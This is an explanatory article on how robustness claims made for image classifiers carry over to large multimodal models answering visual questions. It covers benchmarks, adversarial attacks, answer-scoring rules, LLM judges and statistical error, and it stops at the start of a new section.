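# Visual question answering and large multimodal models as a test of robustness claims made for image classifiers

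## What does a robustness claim say, and what changes when the model answers questions?

In computer vision, a model is robust if it stays accurate when its input changes in ways that leave the right answer the same. Most of the evidence on robustness comes from image classifiers, which assign an image one label from a fixed list. Researchers most often use the list from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images. Large multimodal models instead take an image together with text and reply in text, so a person can upload a photograph and ask about anything in it. Researchers call this task visual question answering, or VQA.

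A robustness claim is a statement that a model stays accurate on a particular task when its input changes in a particular way. A classifier may stay accurate on foggy images but fail on cartoons, and a model that reliably names the objects in blurred photographs may still miscount them. Whether a result about classifiers carries over to multimodal models therefore depends on the input changes and tasks tested in each case.

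### Three ways to change a classifier's input

A classifier $f$ is right about an image $x$ with correct label $y$ when $f(x) = y$. Its clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it labels correctly. A robustness test replaces $x$ with another image $x'$ whose correct label a person could still give.

One way to get such images is to collect pictures unlike the training data, which produces a distribution shift. Three collections recur in the literature:

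- For ImageNet-A, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, gathered 7,500 unmodified photographs that ResNet-50, a standard classifier, had got wrong.
- For ImageNet-R, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, gathered 30,000 paintings, cartoons, embroideries, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.
- Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, collected 50,000 photographs of objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints.

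Accuracy falls steeply on all of them. ResNet-50 mislabels 63.9% of the renditions in ImageNet-R, compared with 7.9% of ordinary ImageNet photographs from the same 200 classes. On ImageNet-A, DenseNet-121 gets about 2% right, while the dataset's creators put human accuracy at roughly 90%. ResNet-50's failure on ImageNet-A means little because the creators used it to filter the pictures, so the failure of networks that played no part in the filtering is more informative. For ObjectNet, Barbu and colleagues reported drops of 40–45% relative to other benchmarks.

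A corruption is a change such as blur, noise or distortion that the tester applies without regard to the model. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard test, ImageNet-C. It runs ImageNet's validation photographs through 15 algorithms that imitate noise, blur, weather and digital damage such as heavy JPEG compression. Each algorithm runs at five severities, giving 75 versions of each photograph.

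Some corruptions are harder than others, and a plain average of error rates would let the hard ones dominate. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of a fixed reference classifier, AlexNet. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

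and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions:

$$\mathrm{mCE}^f = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \mathrm{CE}^f_c$$

Papers usually print it as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, lower is better, and ResNet-50 scores 76.7.

Most of the improvement in that 76.7 comes from ResNet-50 being a better classifier overall, not a more robust one. ResNet-50 makes 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%) and about 77% as many on corrupted images, so its advantage is smaller on corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a relative version of the score, which subtracts each model's clean error before dividing, and found negligible change from AlexNet to the ResNets. The same ambiguity affects any comparison between an old model and a new one, since accuracy under a change can rise because the model became more robust or because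 it became more accurate on everything.

An adversarial perturbation differs from a corruption in that somebody computes it to make a particular model fail. The attacker adds a small pattern $\delta$ to the image, subject to a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets the attacker move each value by at most four steps, usually too little for a viewer to notice. Within that budget the attacker looks for the pattern that makes the model's loss $L$ (a number that grows as the model gives the right label less probability) as large as possible:

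$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The usual method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker computes how the loss responds to each pixel value and nudges every value in the direction that raises the loss. The attacker then moves any value outside the budget back to the budget's edge and repeats the process, often a few dozen times.

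Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula. Adversarial training means finding parameters that keep the loss low even after the attacker has done their worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

In practice, the trainer attacks each batch of images with PGD and then updates the model on the attacked images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the resulting classifier classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest attacks Mądry and colleagues tried.

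Anyone can recompute a corruption score, because it is an average over a known list of changes. An adversarial claim is harder to check because it concerns the worst point in an enormous set, which no attack is certain to find. If an attack fails, the model may be robust or the search may have been poor. Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that their search was adequate for their classifiers. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image, and the losses it reached were nearly all alike. Measured robustness also depends heavily on the attacker's access. The same CIFAR-10 classifier kept more than 64% accuracy against weaker attacks, in which the attacker could not inspect the network, so reporting only those attacks would have made it look far more robust.

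Resistance to one kind of change also does not bring resistance to the others. Hendrycks and colleagues tested an adversarially trained classifier, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, on ImageNet-R. It mislabelled 68.6% of the renditions, more than the ordinary ResNet-50 did, and 25.1% of the ordinary photographs. The gap between the two error rates was 43.5 points, down from 56.0 for the ordinary ResNet-50, but only because the adversarially trained model made so many more errors on ordinary photographs.

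### CLIP: classifying with words

CLIP is the link between classifiers and multimodal models. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it at OpenAI on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet, as described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. Its vision encoder $\phi$ turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and its text encoder $\psi$ turns text into a vector of the same length. For each batch of $N$ image–text pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way) of the $N$ true pairings and lowers it for the $N^2 - N$ false ones.

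To classify a photograph, the user writes a short text for every label, typically "A photo of a" followed by the label, and CLIP picks the text whose vector lies closest to the image's:

$$f(x) = \arg\max_{k} \; \cos\big(\phi(x), \psi(t_k)\big)$$

where $t_k$ is the text for label $k$. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, because CLIP needs no labelled examples from the dataset in question. It reached 76.2% on ImageNet, level with the original ResNet-50. The wording of the texts already makes a difference here. The "A photo of a" template alone added 1.3 points over bare label names, and a bare name can be hopelessly ambiguous: ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds.

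Radford and colleagues found that CLIP closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on photographs from shifted distributions. The advantage was fragile, though. When they fitted a classifier on top of CLIP's vectors using ImageNet's training labels, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. On handwritten digits, which hardly occur in its training data, CLIP's accuracy was 88%, lower than that of a simple statistical model working on raw pixels. Radford and colleagues concluded from this result that CLIP does little about brittle generalisation, and that the approach relies instead on the hope that a large enough training set will leave nothing unfamiliar.

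Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) note in *Robust CLIP*, however, that CLIP is vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, like ordinary classifiers. The attacker only needs to find an image within the perturbation budget whose vector is closer to the text vector for a wrong label than to the one for the right label.

For all its flexibility, CLIP in this role remains a classifier. It can only choose among the texts the user supplies.

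### How a multimodal model gets from pixels to an answer

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an open model that lifts that restriction by attaching CLIP's vision encoder to a language model. LLaVA produces an answer in four steps.

1. The vision encoder turns the image into a grid of vectors, roughly one for each small square of the picture.
2. A projection layer, in the first LLaVA a single matrix $W$, converts each vector into the format the language model uses for words: $H = W\,\phi(x)$, with $\phi(x)$ now standing for the whole grid.
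3. The language model, called Vicuna, receives these converted vectors in one sequence with the words of the question $q$.
4. It writes the answer $a$ one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each depending on the image, the question and the tokens so far:

$$p(a \mid x, q) = \prod_{i} p(a_i \mid x, q, a_{<i})$$

Step 1 differs from how CLIP itself uses its encoder. Zero-shot classification reduces the whole image to one vector. LLaVA-1.5, the successor that many robustness studies test, uses a version of the encoder that divides a 336-pixel image into a 24 × 24 grid of 14-pixel squares, and the language model receives a vector for each of the 576 squares. The language model can therefore use details that a single vector might lose.

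Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. They first trained only the projection layer, on 595,000 captioned images, and then trained it together with the language model on 158,000 examples of instructions and responses about images. The vision encoder stayed frozen throughout. This matters for robustness because anyone who downloads CLIP has an exact copy of the part of LLaVA that processes the image. Schlarmann and colleagues point out that OpenFlamingo, another open multimodal model, uses CLIP's encoder in the same way.

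Other designs connect the parts differently. LLaVA-1.5 replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network (*Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2024), and the BLIP-2 family uses a larger module called a Q-former. But the three-part arrangement has lasted, and the survey *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) presents LLaVA as a minimal template for it.

GPT-4V (GPT-4 with vision) was the commercial model that brought image questions to a wide public. It let users of OpenAI's GPT-4 submit images for analysis, and OpenAI was making it broadly available in September 2023, according to the company's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (25 September 2023). Researchers tested it heavily in the following months. Much stronger models have since replaced it, so its scores reflect the technology of 2023. Recent benchmarks such as *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) test newer model families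 with public weights, including Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Molmo2.

VQA is older than any of these models. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) introduced its best-known dataset, VQA v2. The dataset contains about 1.1 million image-question pairs drawn from about 200,000 everyday photographs, with ten human answers per pair. Most questions come with two similar photographs that call for different answers, to prevent models from succeeding by guessing from the question alone.

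The systems that Goyal and colleagues tested on it were themselves classifiers, which read the question and the image and then chose from the 1,000 or 3,000 most frequent answers in the training data. Questions therefore became part of the task years before free-text answers did, and the two bring different complications.

### The two claims side by side

For a large multimodal model $M$, the counterpart of $f(x') = y$ also depends on the question $q$ and a scoring rule $g$ for accepting or rejecting the reply.

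| | Image classifier | Large multimodal model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | changed image $x'$ | changed image $x'$ and question $q$ |
| Output | one label from a fixed list | free text $M(x', q)$ |
| Right if | $f(x') = y$ | $g$ accepts $M(x', q)$ |
| Accuracy counts | images | pairs of image and question |
| An attacker works against | the label | the answer to $q$, or the image's vectors |

Take a photograph of two sheep in a field. A classifier has one job, to output "sheep", and it either does so or fails. A multimodal model might face three questions about the same picture:

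- What animals are these?
- How many animals are there?
- Was this photograph taken indoors or outdoors?

Only the question about the kind of animal requires the model to recognise a sheep. Suppose that a change to the photograph destroys that ability and nothing else. The classifier's accuracy on this picture falls from 100% to 0%, while the multimodal model still answers two of the three questions correctly and scores 67%. The higher score does not make it more robust, since the damage to recognition is the same and the other two questions are about things the change did not affect. If all three questions had been about the species, it would also have scored 0%. Accuracy on a VQA dataset always depends in this way on which questions its writers chose to ask.

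Another weakness of the indoors-or-outdoors question is that a model can guess the answer. Most photographs of sheep show them outside, and a language model's training text also links sheep with the outdoors. Any hint of sheep is therefore enough for the model to guess "outdoors" without using the rest of the picture, and it might well give that answer with no picture at all. A classifier can also rely on regularities in its training images, but it has no question to provide hints. A correct answer under heavy fog may therefore mean that the model can still extract the relevant details from the image, or that it guessed without them.

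A robustness claim also depends on the rule used to mark the model's replies. Asked what animals these are, a model might write "sheep", "lambs", "a ewe with her young" or "two woolly animals grazing". A person would probably accept most of these, but a rule that requires the exact word "sheep" would accept only the first. VQA v2's rule compares the reply with the ten human answers. In the multiple-choice tests of Saxena and colleagues, the rule extracts the option the model picked and checks it against the right one. If blur leads a model to write "the picture is too unclear to tell", the rule will mark an honest reply wrong, and the score will fall as much as if the model had written "goats".

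A classifier's robustness claim is a special case of the multimodal one, with a fixed question and a fixed list of answers. Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, turned LLaVA into a classifier by always asking for the main object in the image, in a single word or phrase. They put the reply into the "a photo of" template and used CLIP's text encoder to find the nearest label. This makes the two settings comparable, so this sort of test is the fairest way to check whether a classification result carries over, though it leaves out most of what people use multimodal models for.

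The difference that causes most trouble in practice is the attacker's. Against a classifier there is one loss to maximise. Against a multimodal model an attacker can run an end-to-end attack, which works through the whole system and makes the correct answer to the actual question as improbable as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; -\log p(a \mid x+\delta, q)$$

The attacker can instead run an encoder-only attack, which ignores the question and the language model and only pushes the image's vector away from the text of the correct label. Cui and colleagues chose this kind, partly because computing gradients through a large language model takes so much computation. Their opening example is a photograph of two sheep, perturbed to push its vector away from "a photo of a sheep". LLaVA then got questions about the sheep completely wrong but still answered correctly about other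 things in the scene. It also recovered on one question about the attacked content when the wording supplied more context.

The answers that survive in such an example don't show that the model is resilient, because the perturbation wasn't computed to change them. The best perturbation against "outdoors" would, by definition, raise the loss on that answer at least as much as one computed against "sheep" within the same budget. Accuracy under an encoder-only attack is therefore an upper bound on the model's worst-case accuracy, and may be well above it.

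## How are answers scored, and how much does the scoring change the result?

Testers of a multimodal model must decide which of its written replies to accept as correct, and that decision can change accuracy by more than the image corruptions in a robustness test do. When Saxena and colleagues applied mild corruptions to the images in MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult ten-option questions, the most harmful corruption lowered each model's accuracy by between 2.8 and 9.0 percentage points. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, raised one model's ImageNet accuracy by 9.3 points by changing only the rule for marking its replies.

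### ImageNet accuracy under different rules

The effect of scoring is easiest to see on ImageNet photographs, because both kinds of model can classify them. In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) asked ten multimodal models what type of object was in a photograph, and counted a reply as right if it contained the correct class name. GPT-4 Turbo, a version of GPT-4 with vision, got 48.5% right when it answered freely and 60.6% when the prompt listed the classes. EVA-G, a vision encoder of the same type as CLIP, got 79.2% as a zero-shot classifier. LLaVA-1.5-7B got 22.8%, while the CLIP encoder inside it got 74.8%.

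These models are now long out of date, but the experiments on LLaVA are still instructive, because its weights are public and Zhang and colleagues could score it in several ways. They first stopped it from writing freely. For each class name they computed the probability that LLaVA would give that name as its reply, and they took the most probable name as its answer. Accuracy rose to 35.3%. They then corrected for names that the language model favours whatever the picture shows, by ranking each label $k$ with the score

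$$s_k = t\,p(k \mid x, q) + (1-t)\,p(k \mid q)$$

where $x$ is the image, $q$ is the question and $t$ is a number the researchers choose. With $t$ above 1 the second term is negative, so a name loses ground if it is probable even without the image. This technique, called classifier-free guidance, brought LLaVA to 47.6%.

The last method ignored LLaVA's text output. It averaged the vectors in LLaVA's last layer and trained a simple linear classifier, called a linear probe, on them. The probe reached 77.1%. It has an unfair advantage over the other methods because it learns from ImageNet's own labelled training images, but it could not have done so well unless LLaVA had kept most of the information needed to tell the classes apart.

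Zhang and colleagues traced LLaVA's failure to name the objects to its training data. LLaVA was right 82.7% of the time on classes whose names occurred more than 10,000 times in that data, and 3.0% on classes whose names occurred fewer than ten times. When they trained only the projection layer further on ImageNet, accuracy rose to 85.7%. The original 22.8% therefore mostly reflects which names LLaVA had learned to attach to pictures.

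The difference in starting accuracy matters for robustness because it limits how far each score can fall. If fog removed all the visual information from LLaVA's input, its free-generation score could fall by at most 22.8 points, while the probe's score could fall by about 77. A small drop in the free-generation score is therefore weak evidence that the vision encoder is robust to fog.

Requiring a reply to contain the class name can be too strict. On StanfordCars, a dataset of car photographs, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.1% without a list of classes and 58.2% with one. The labels specify make, model and year, but a prompt without the class list doesn't indicate that the year is needed. The rule is also too generous to replies that list several candidates, one of which happens to be right. Missing synonyms were a smaller problem on ImageNet, where accepting alternative names for each class added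 only 1.7 to 3.3 points.

Kisel and colleagues compared the available protocols more systematically, on 31,250 ImageNet photographs from 625 classes. In their closed-world protocol, the prompt lists all 1,000 ImageNet classes and the reply has to match the correct name. Models often name something that isn't on the list. GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4 Turbo, called one bird a seagull, which is a sensible answer but not an ImageNet class. Earlier studies had marked such replies wrong. Kisel and colleagues also tried using a text encoder to match off-list replies to the nearest class name, much as Cui and colleagues did with LLaVA's replies. In their open-world protocol, the prompt gives no list and the text encoder matches every reply to a class.

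| Model | Class list, off-list replies wrong | Class list, off-list replies mapped | No list, all replies mapped | Share of replies off the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.4% | 52.7% | 62.0% | 26.8% |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.1% | 64.3% | 59.2% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.9% | 66.7% | 68.7% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75.4% | 76.4% | 70.9% | 5.3% |

LLaVA-OneVision, a later relative of LLaVA, trails InternVL3.5 by 20.7 points under the strict closed-world rule but leads it by 2.8 points in the open-world test. Both tests use the same photographs, but the open-world test also uses a different prompt, so only the 9.3-point difference between the first two columns comes purely from the scoring. Which model appears to recognise objects better still depends on which column a reader sees.

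Off-list replies could also distort a robustness test, because they are more common on difficult pictures. On photographs that contain no ImageNet object, LLaVA-OneVision's off-list rate rises from 26.8% to 42.5%. If blur or noise has a similar effect, the strict rule will count some failures to keep to the list as failures to recognise the object. Kisel and colleagues did not test corrupted images, so the size of this effect is unknown.

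Multiple choice prevents answers outside the class list by offering only a few names, but the score then depends on which wrong options are offered. On a sample of 625 photographs, GPT-4o picked the original ImageNet label 99.6% of the time when the three wrong options were random classes. When Kisel and colleagues chose wrong options that a strong classifier tends to confuse with the right one, accuracy fell to 90.7%, and with all 999 other classes as options it was 74.7%. Random wrong options could easily hide the effect of a corruption such as blur, because a photograph too blurred to show a terrier's breed can still be clear enough to rule out "toaster".

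Details that papers seldom discuss can change scores just as much. LLaVA-OneVision scored 42.6% on the 625 photographs when it received one per request, and 27.2% when it received ten. It scored 7.7% when asked for the number of the class instead of its name. GPT-4o's accuracy was stable when Kisel and colleagues batched unrelated photographs. On a larger sample, however, it rose from 75.8% to 86.0% when all the photographs in a batch came from the same class, because the model tended to repeat one label for the whole batch. Sorting the images by class for convenience would therefore unintentionally raise the score by about ten points.

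Changing the answer key also changes the scores. Annotators working with Kisel and colleagues relabelled all 31,250 photographs and allowed each one several correct labels. About 38% of the photographs needed more than one, and for nearly 10% the original ImageNet label was not among the correct ones. With the new key, GPT-4o rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, while EVA-02, the best classifier in the comparison, went from 90.1% to 90.0%. The gap between them shrank from 13.7 points to 7.7. Kisel and colleagues counted any reply as right on the 4% of photographs with no valid label, but the gap is still only 8.0 points when those are left out.

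A likely reason is that EVA-02 learned the quirks of ImageNet's training labels, and the old key marked its answers correct when they reproduced those quirks. On photographs whose single correct label differs from the original one, GPT-4o scored 38.3% and EVA-02 26.8%. The new key has errors too. Annotators rechecked photographs for which the new key had rejected the original label. In about half of the cases where GPT-4o had disagreed with the new key, they accepted GPT-4o's answer, alone or alongside another.

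The difference between GPT-4 Turbo's 60.6% and GPT-4o's 76.4% is not a measure of progress between the two models, because the studies used different classes, prompts and marking rules. Zhang and colleagues drew on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, while Kisel and colleagues left out most wild animals, which non-experts find very hard to label.

### String matching in visual question answering

In visual question answering, the standard rule of comparing a reply with the answers of ten people comes from *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015). If $m$ of the ten gave exactly the answer $a$, a model that gives it scores

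$$\mathrm{acc}(a) = \min\left(\frac{m}{3},\, 1\right)$$

An answer thus earns full marks if at least three people gave it and partial marks if one or two did. The official scoring code uses a slightly different version. According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, it leaves out each of the ten people in turn, applies the formula to the remaining nine and averages the ten results, to make a model's score comparable with a person's. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives this averaged rule in full, which for ten answers $a_1, \dots, a_{10}$ comes to

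$$\mathrm{acc}(a) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} \min\Big(1,\; \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq k} \mathbf{1}[a_j = a]\Big)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a_j = a]$ is 1 if person $j$ gave the answer $a$ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model answers "lambs" and two of the ten people wrote "lambs" as well. The simple formula gives 2/3, or 0.67. In the averaged version, leaving out one of the eight people who wrote something else still leaves two matches, for a score of 2/3. Leaving out one of the two who wrote "lambs" leaves a single match, for a score of 1/3. The average is

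$$\frac{8 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 2 \times \tfrac{1}{3}}{10} = 0.60$$

| People who gave the answer | Simple formula | Averaged official version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 4 or more | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two versions of the scoring method give slightly different results, which can look like a drop in accuracy if one is used for clean images and the other for altered images.

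The scoring rule can also be surprisingly generous when people only partly agree. The survey *Visual Question Answering* (2016) found that on more than 13% of the yes/no questions in the original dataset, more than three people had said yes and more than three had said no, so either answer earns full marks. A program that always answers yes would score 71% on the yes/no questions, when it ought to score about 50%. Corrupting the image cannot lower the part of a score that a model can earn without using the image, which is one reason researchers also measure scores with the image withheld.

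The rule is more often too harsh. Before comparing answers, the scoring code converts everything to lower case, changes number words to digits, and strips articles and most punctuation. "The sheep." therefore counts as "sheep", but "There are two sheep" does not count as "2". Agrawal and colleagues had sensible reasons for requiring an exact match. About 89% of the human answers were a single word, and softer measures of word similarity tend to treat "left" and "right" as nearly equivalent. The systems of 2015 also had no trouble with the format, because they chose their answers from the training data, but the format is a problem for models that write sentences.

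In *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023) measured how often string matching misjudges answers. They collected human verdicts on about 22,100 answers from four models, with five people judging each answer. In 16.3% of cases, at least four of the five people accepted an answer that string matching had given less than half marks. In 1.7%, people rejected an answer that string matching had accepted. The researchers then examined 400 of the wrongly rejected answers by hand. The most common reasons were that the question allowed several good answers (34%), that the answer was more or less detailed or wordy than the reference (28%), and that it used a synonym (21%). One model answered "american" when asked whose flag was in the picture, and scored zero because the reference answers were "usa" and "united states of america".

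A harsh rule need not ruin a robustness test, though, provided it is equally harsh on clean and altered images. Suppose that a rule accepts a share $s$ of the right answers and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. A model whose true accuracy is $A$ then has a measured accuracy of

$$\hat{A} = sA + f(1 - A)$$

If $s$ and $f$ stay constant, the measured drop is $(s - f)$ times the true drop. With $s = 0.8$ and $f = 0$, a true fall from 80% to 70% is measured as a fall from 64% to 56%, or 8 points instead of 10, which is a tolerable error. But suppose the model also becomes wordier on blurred images, perhaps adding that the picture is hard to make out, and $s$ falls to 0.7. Measured accuracy on blurred images is then 49%, a drop of 15 points, and 7 of those points come from the wordier replies, not from more wrong answers.

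### What changes when a language model does the marking

One remedy for over-strict matching is to let a language model decide whether a reply means the same as the reference. In an early version by Mañas and colleagues, the judge receives the question, the human answers, the reply and eight worked examples, but not the image. It writes a short reason and then a rating from 1 to 3, which the researchers convert to 0, 0.5 or 1. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the rank correlation between its scores and the human verdicts was 68.9 (100 means perfect agreement), compared with 60.1 for string matching.

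However, the judge sometimes accepted wrong answers, such as "sink" when the question asked what a particular kind of sink is called. String matching agreed with people slightly better than the judge did on VQA v2 answers from BLIP, an older model that was wrong more often. Mañas and colleagues attribute this to the judge's tendency to accept wrong answers, which does more harm when more answers are wrong. A robustness test creates this situation because models give more wrong answers on altered images than on clean ones. In the formula above, a lenient judge has a high $f$, which makes the drop look smaller.

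Judges have improved since then and are now common in VQA research. *Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026), a study of questions that need outside knowledge, accepts any reply that exactly matches the reference and sends the rest to three language models, which decide by majority vote. *MemLens* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory in multimodal models, uses a single judge because its answers include dates, rankings and refusals that string matching handles badly. That judge agreed with the consensus of three people on 93.6% of 484 items. Even a small model can judge short answers. In *Faithful GRPO* (2026), a language model with 4 billion parameters marked answers to spatial reasoning questions almost identically to GPT-5, though both models could be making the same errors.

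A judge can score most answers correctly and still do poorly on the ambiguous ones. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that judges made the right decision on about 96–97% of all answers but on only 60–70% of ambiguous ones. With a basic prompt, 81% of their errors were too lenient, compared with 52% with a prompt containing long examples, although overall accuracy hardly changed. Blurred and noisy images seem likely to produce more vague or hedged answers, so a judge's accuracy on clean images may overstate its accuracy on degraded ones.

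Judge models that have to look at the image can also be unreliable. *Towards Robust Evaluation of Visual Activity Recognition* (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini whether a given verb described an image. Both accepted more verbs than people did, and they differed noticeably from each other. In a robustness test, a judge that saw the altered image might misread it in the same way as the model under test. It is safer to give the judge only the question, the reference answer and the reply, as Mañas and colleagues did.

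Some tests don't need a judge. *ReCoQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about property data that involves no images, found that scores from a judge and from exact matching differed by less than 0.4 points for all four models it compared. The judge still made odd decisions on individual answers, such as rejecting correct lists in a different order, or accepting replies that listed the items without counting them when the question asked for a number. For counts, colours and yes/no questions, where the prompt can insist on a short reply, exact matching takes little compute and anyone can repeat it. Judges are more useful when good answers vary in wording.

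### Multiple choice and the order of the options

Many recent benchmarks avoid free-text marking by offering lettered options, but the tester still has to work out which option the model chose. *MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 3,217 questions about images, does this in two steps. A simple rule first looks for a letter in the reply. If it finds none, GPT-4 matches the reply to one of the options or to none of them. On about 420 replies that the rule could not match, GPT-4 chose the same option as people 91.5% of the time.

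The second step greatly raises the scores of models that don't keep to the format. It added 23.2 points to the accuracy of VisualGLM, an early open model, and 15.0 points to that of Qwen-VL-Plus, a commercial one. GPT-4V gained 3.6 points. A test that used only the simple rule would have ranked these models partly by how well they follow the format.

MMBench also introduced a stricter way of scoring called circular evaluation. The model answers each question as many times as there are options, and the options shift one place each time. For example, if a question asks how many apples are in a picture and the options are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the correct answer, 4, appears under A in the first pass, D in the second, C in the third and B in the fourth. The model scores a point only if it picks the right option every time.

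GPT-4V's accuracy on MMBench's development questions fell from 85.1% with a single pass to 74.3% under circular evaluation, though the images and questions were identical. The other models lost between about 5 and 34 points, with OpenFlamingo falling from 36.7% to 2.6%.

Lucky guesses explain part of the gap between single-pass and circular scores. With four options, a model that guesses at random gets 25% in a single pass but only $(1/4)^4$, or 0.4%, under circular evaluation. A model that always picks A gets about 25% in a single pass and 0% under circular evaluation. If GPT-4V had always answered some questions correctly and guessed at random on the rest, its single-pass score would imply that the first group made up about 80% of the questions. Its circular score would then also have been about 80%, but it was 6 points lower. Some MMBench questions have only two or three options, which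 makes a lucky guess more likely and would explain part of the remaining difference. Questions on which the model could rule out some of the options would explain more of it. A model that rules out two of four options and then guesses is right half the time in one pass, but in all four passes only one time in sixteen. Refusals also lowered GPT-4V's score slightly, mostly because it would not name celebrities. Counting every refusal as correct would have raised its score on the test questions from 74.3% to 76.2%.

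Circular evaluation can therefore better measure what a model can reliably answer, but it also changes the size of a robustness drop. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on clean images and 90% on blurred ones, and its errors are independent across passes. A single-pass test shows a drop of 5 points. Under circular evaluation with four options, accuracy is $0.95^4$, or 81%, on clean images and $0.90^4$, or 66%, on blurred ones, a drop of almost 16 points. Real errors on the same question are far from independent, so the drop will grow by less than this, but drops from the two kinds of test are still not comparable. The scoring method also changes the gap between models on clean images. LLaVA-1.5's larger version beat its smaller one by 2.1 points with a single pass and by 4.7 with circular evaluation.

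*DARE* (Sterz, Pfeiffer and Vulić, 2025) also varied the wording of the options, which rotation leaves unchanged. It drew three different sets of four options for each question, each with one correct answer, and gave a model credit only if it got all three right. This worst-case accuracy was up to 33.6% lower than ordinary accuracy. Requiring replies in JSON, a structured data format, improved the results of Google's Gemini but worsened those of LLaVA 1.6 and Idefics2. Comparing models under a single format can therefore favour one of them for reasons unrelated to images.

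### How large a drop has to be before it means anything

Even with a perfect marking rule, accuracy on a few hundred questions is only an estimate. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ questions right, the standard error of that share, meaning its typical distance from the value an unlimited supply of similar questions would give, is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In Saxena and colleagues' study, the model Gemma-3-12B correctly answered 33.0% of 532 MMMU-Pro questions on clean images. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.33 \times 0.67 / 532}$, or 2.0 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 37%. For GPT-4o's 76.4% accuracy on Kisel and colleagues' 31,250 photographs, the standard error is only 0.24 points. Studies of question answering often have to account for sampling error that classification studies can usually ignore.

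A robustness test compares two such estimates. If the clean and the altered images came with different questions, the standard error of the drop would be about 2.9 points. But the questions are normally the same, and that helps, because a question the model gets right both times, or wrong both times, contributes nothing to the difference. Only the answers that change matter. If $b$ answers turn from right to wrong and $c$ turn from wrong to right, then

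$$\text{drop} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose a model answers 532 questions, and blurring the images turns 50 right answers wrong and 35 wrong answers right. The net loss is 15 answers, or 2.8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.7 points. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about −0.6 to 6.2 points, so the blur may have done no harm. If changes in either direction were equally likely, 85 changed answers would split at least this unevenly about one time in eight.

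Now suppose that blur turns 20 answers wrong and 5 right. The net loss is again 15 answers, but the standard error is only 0.9 points, a third of the drop. Readers need $b$ and $c$ as well as the two accuracies, which are the same in both cases even though the evidence is weak in the first and strong in the second.

The 2.8 points in this example equal the smallest of the worst-case drops that Saxena and colleagues measured with mild corruptions on MMMU-Pro. Each worst-case drop is the largest of 42, one for each corruption, and chance usually inflates the largest of 42 noisy measurements. The biggest worst-case drop, 9.0 points, is harder to dismiss because it is more than three standard errors even by the cruder calculation that treats the two sets of questions as different.

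Published error bars don't always cover this kind of uncertainty. Kisel and colleagues report that GPT-4o scored 74.7% on 625 photographs, with a 95% range of ±0.2 points, but that range comes from repeated runs on the same photographs. The standard error from the choice of photographs is about 1.7 points, and adding questions would reduce it but repeating the test would not. Saxena and colleagues' 532 questions are a 20% sample of MMMU-Pro. If the full set had shown the invented 50-to-35 split in the same proportions, the standard error would have been about 0.8 points and the 2.8-point drop would have been clear.

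## How much of a question-answering score depends on the image?

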